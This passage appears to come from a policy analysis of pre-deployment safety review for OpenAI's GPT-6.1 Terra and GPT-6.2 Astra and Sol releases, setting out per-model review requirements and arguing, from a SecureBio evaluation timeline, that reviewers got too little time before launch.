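| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Full body, unless two reviewers confirm that it adds no danger beyond Astra |
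| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full body, because of the new tests for self-improvement |

Terra is the case most open to abuse. The company documented it as an addendum, which makes the change sound minor even though a new model can behave differently from the one the original document describes. The two reviewers should therefore see the complete test results, not just a list of differences.

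Reviews will also overlap. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, the day the Terra document came out. It reported the missing refusals four days later, got revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday. OpenAI already had the preliminary findings, but anyone who wanted to read the final report before voting had one full working day. A rule giving members five working days with the complete evidence would have delayed the launch by about three days, to the end of that week.
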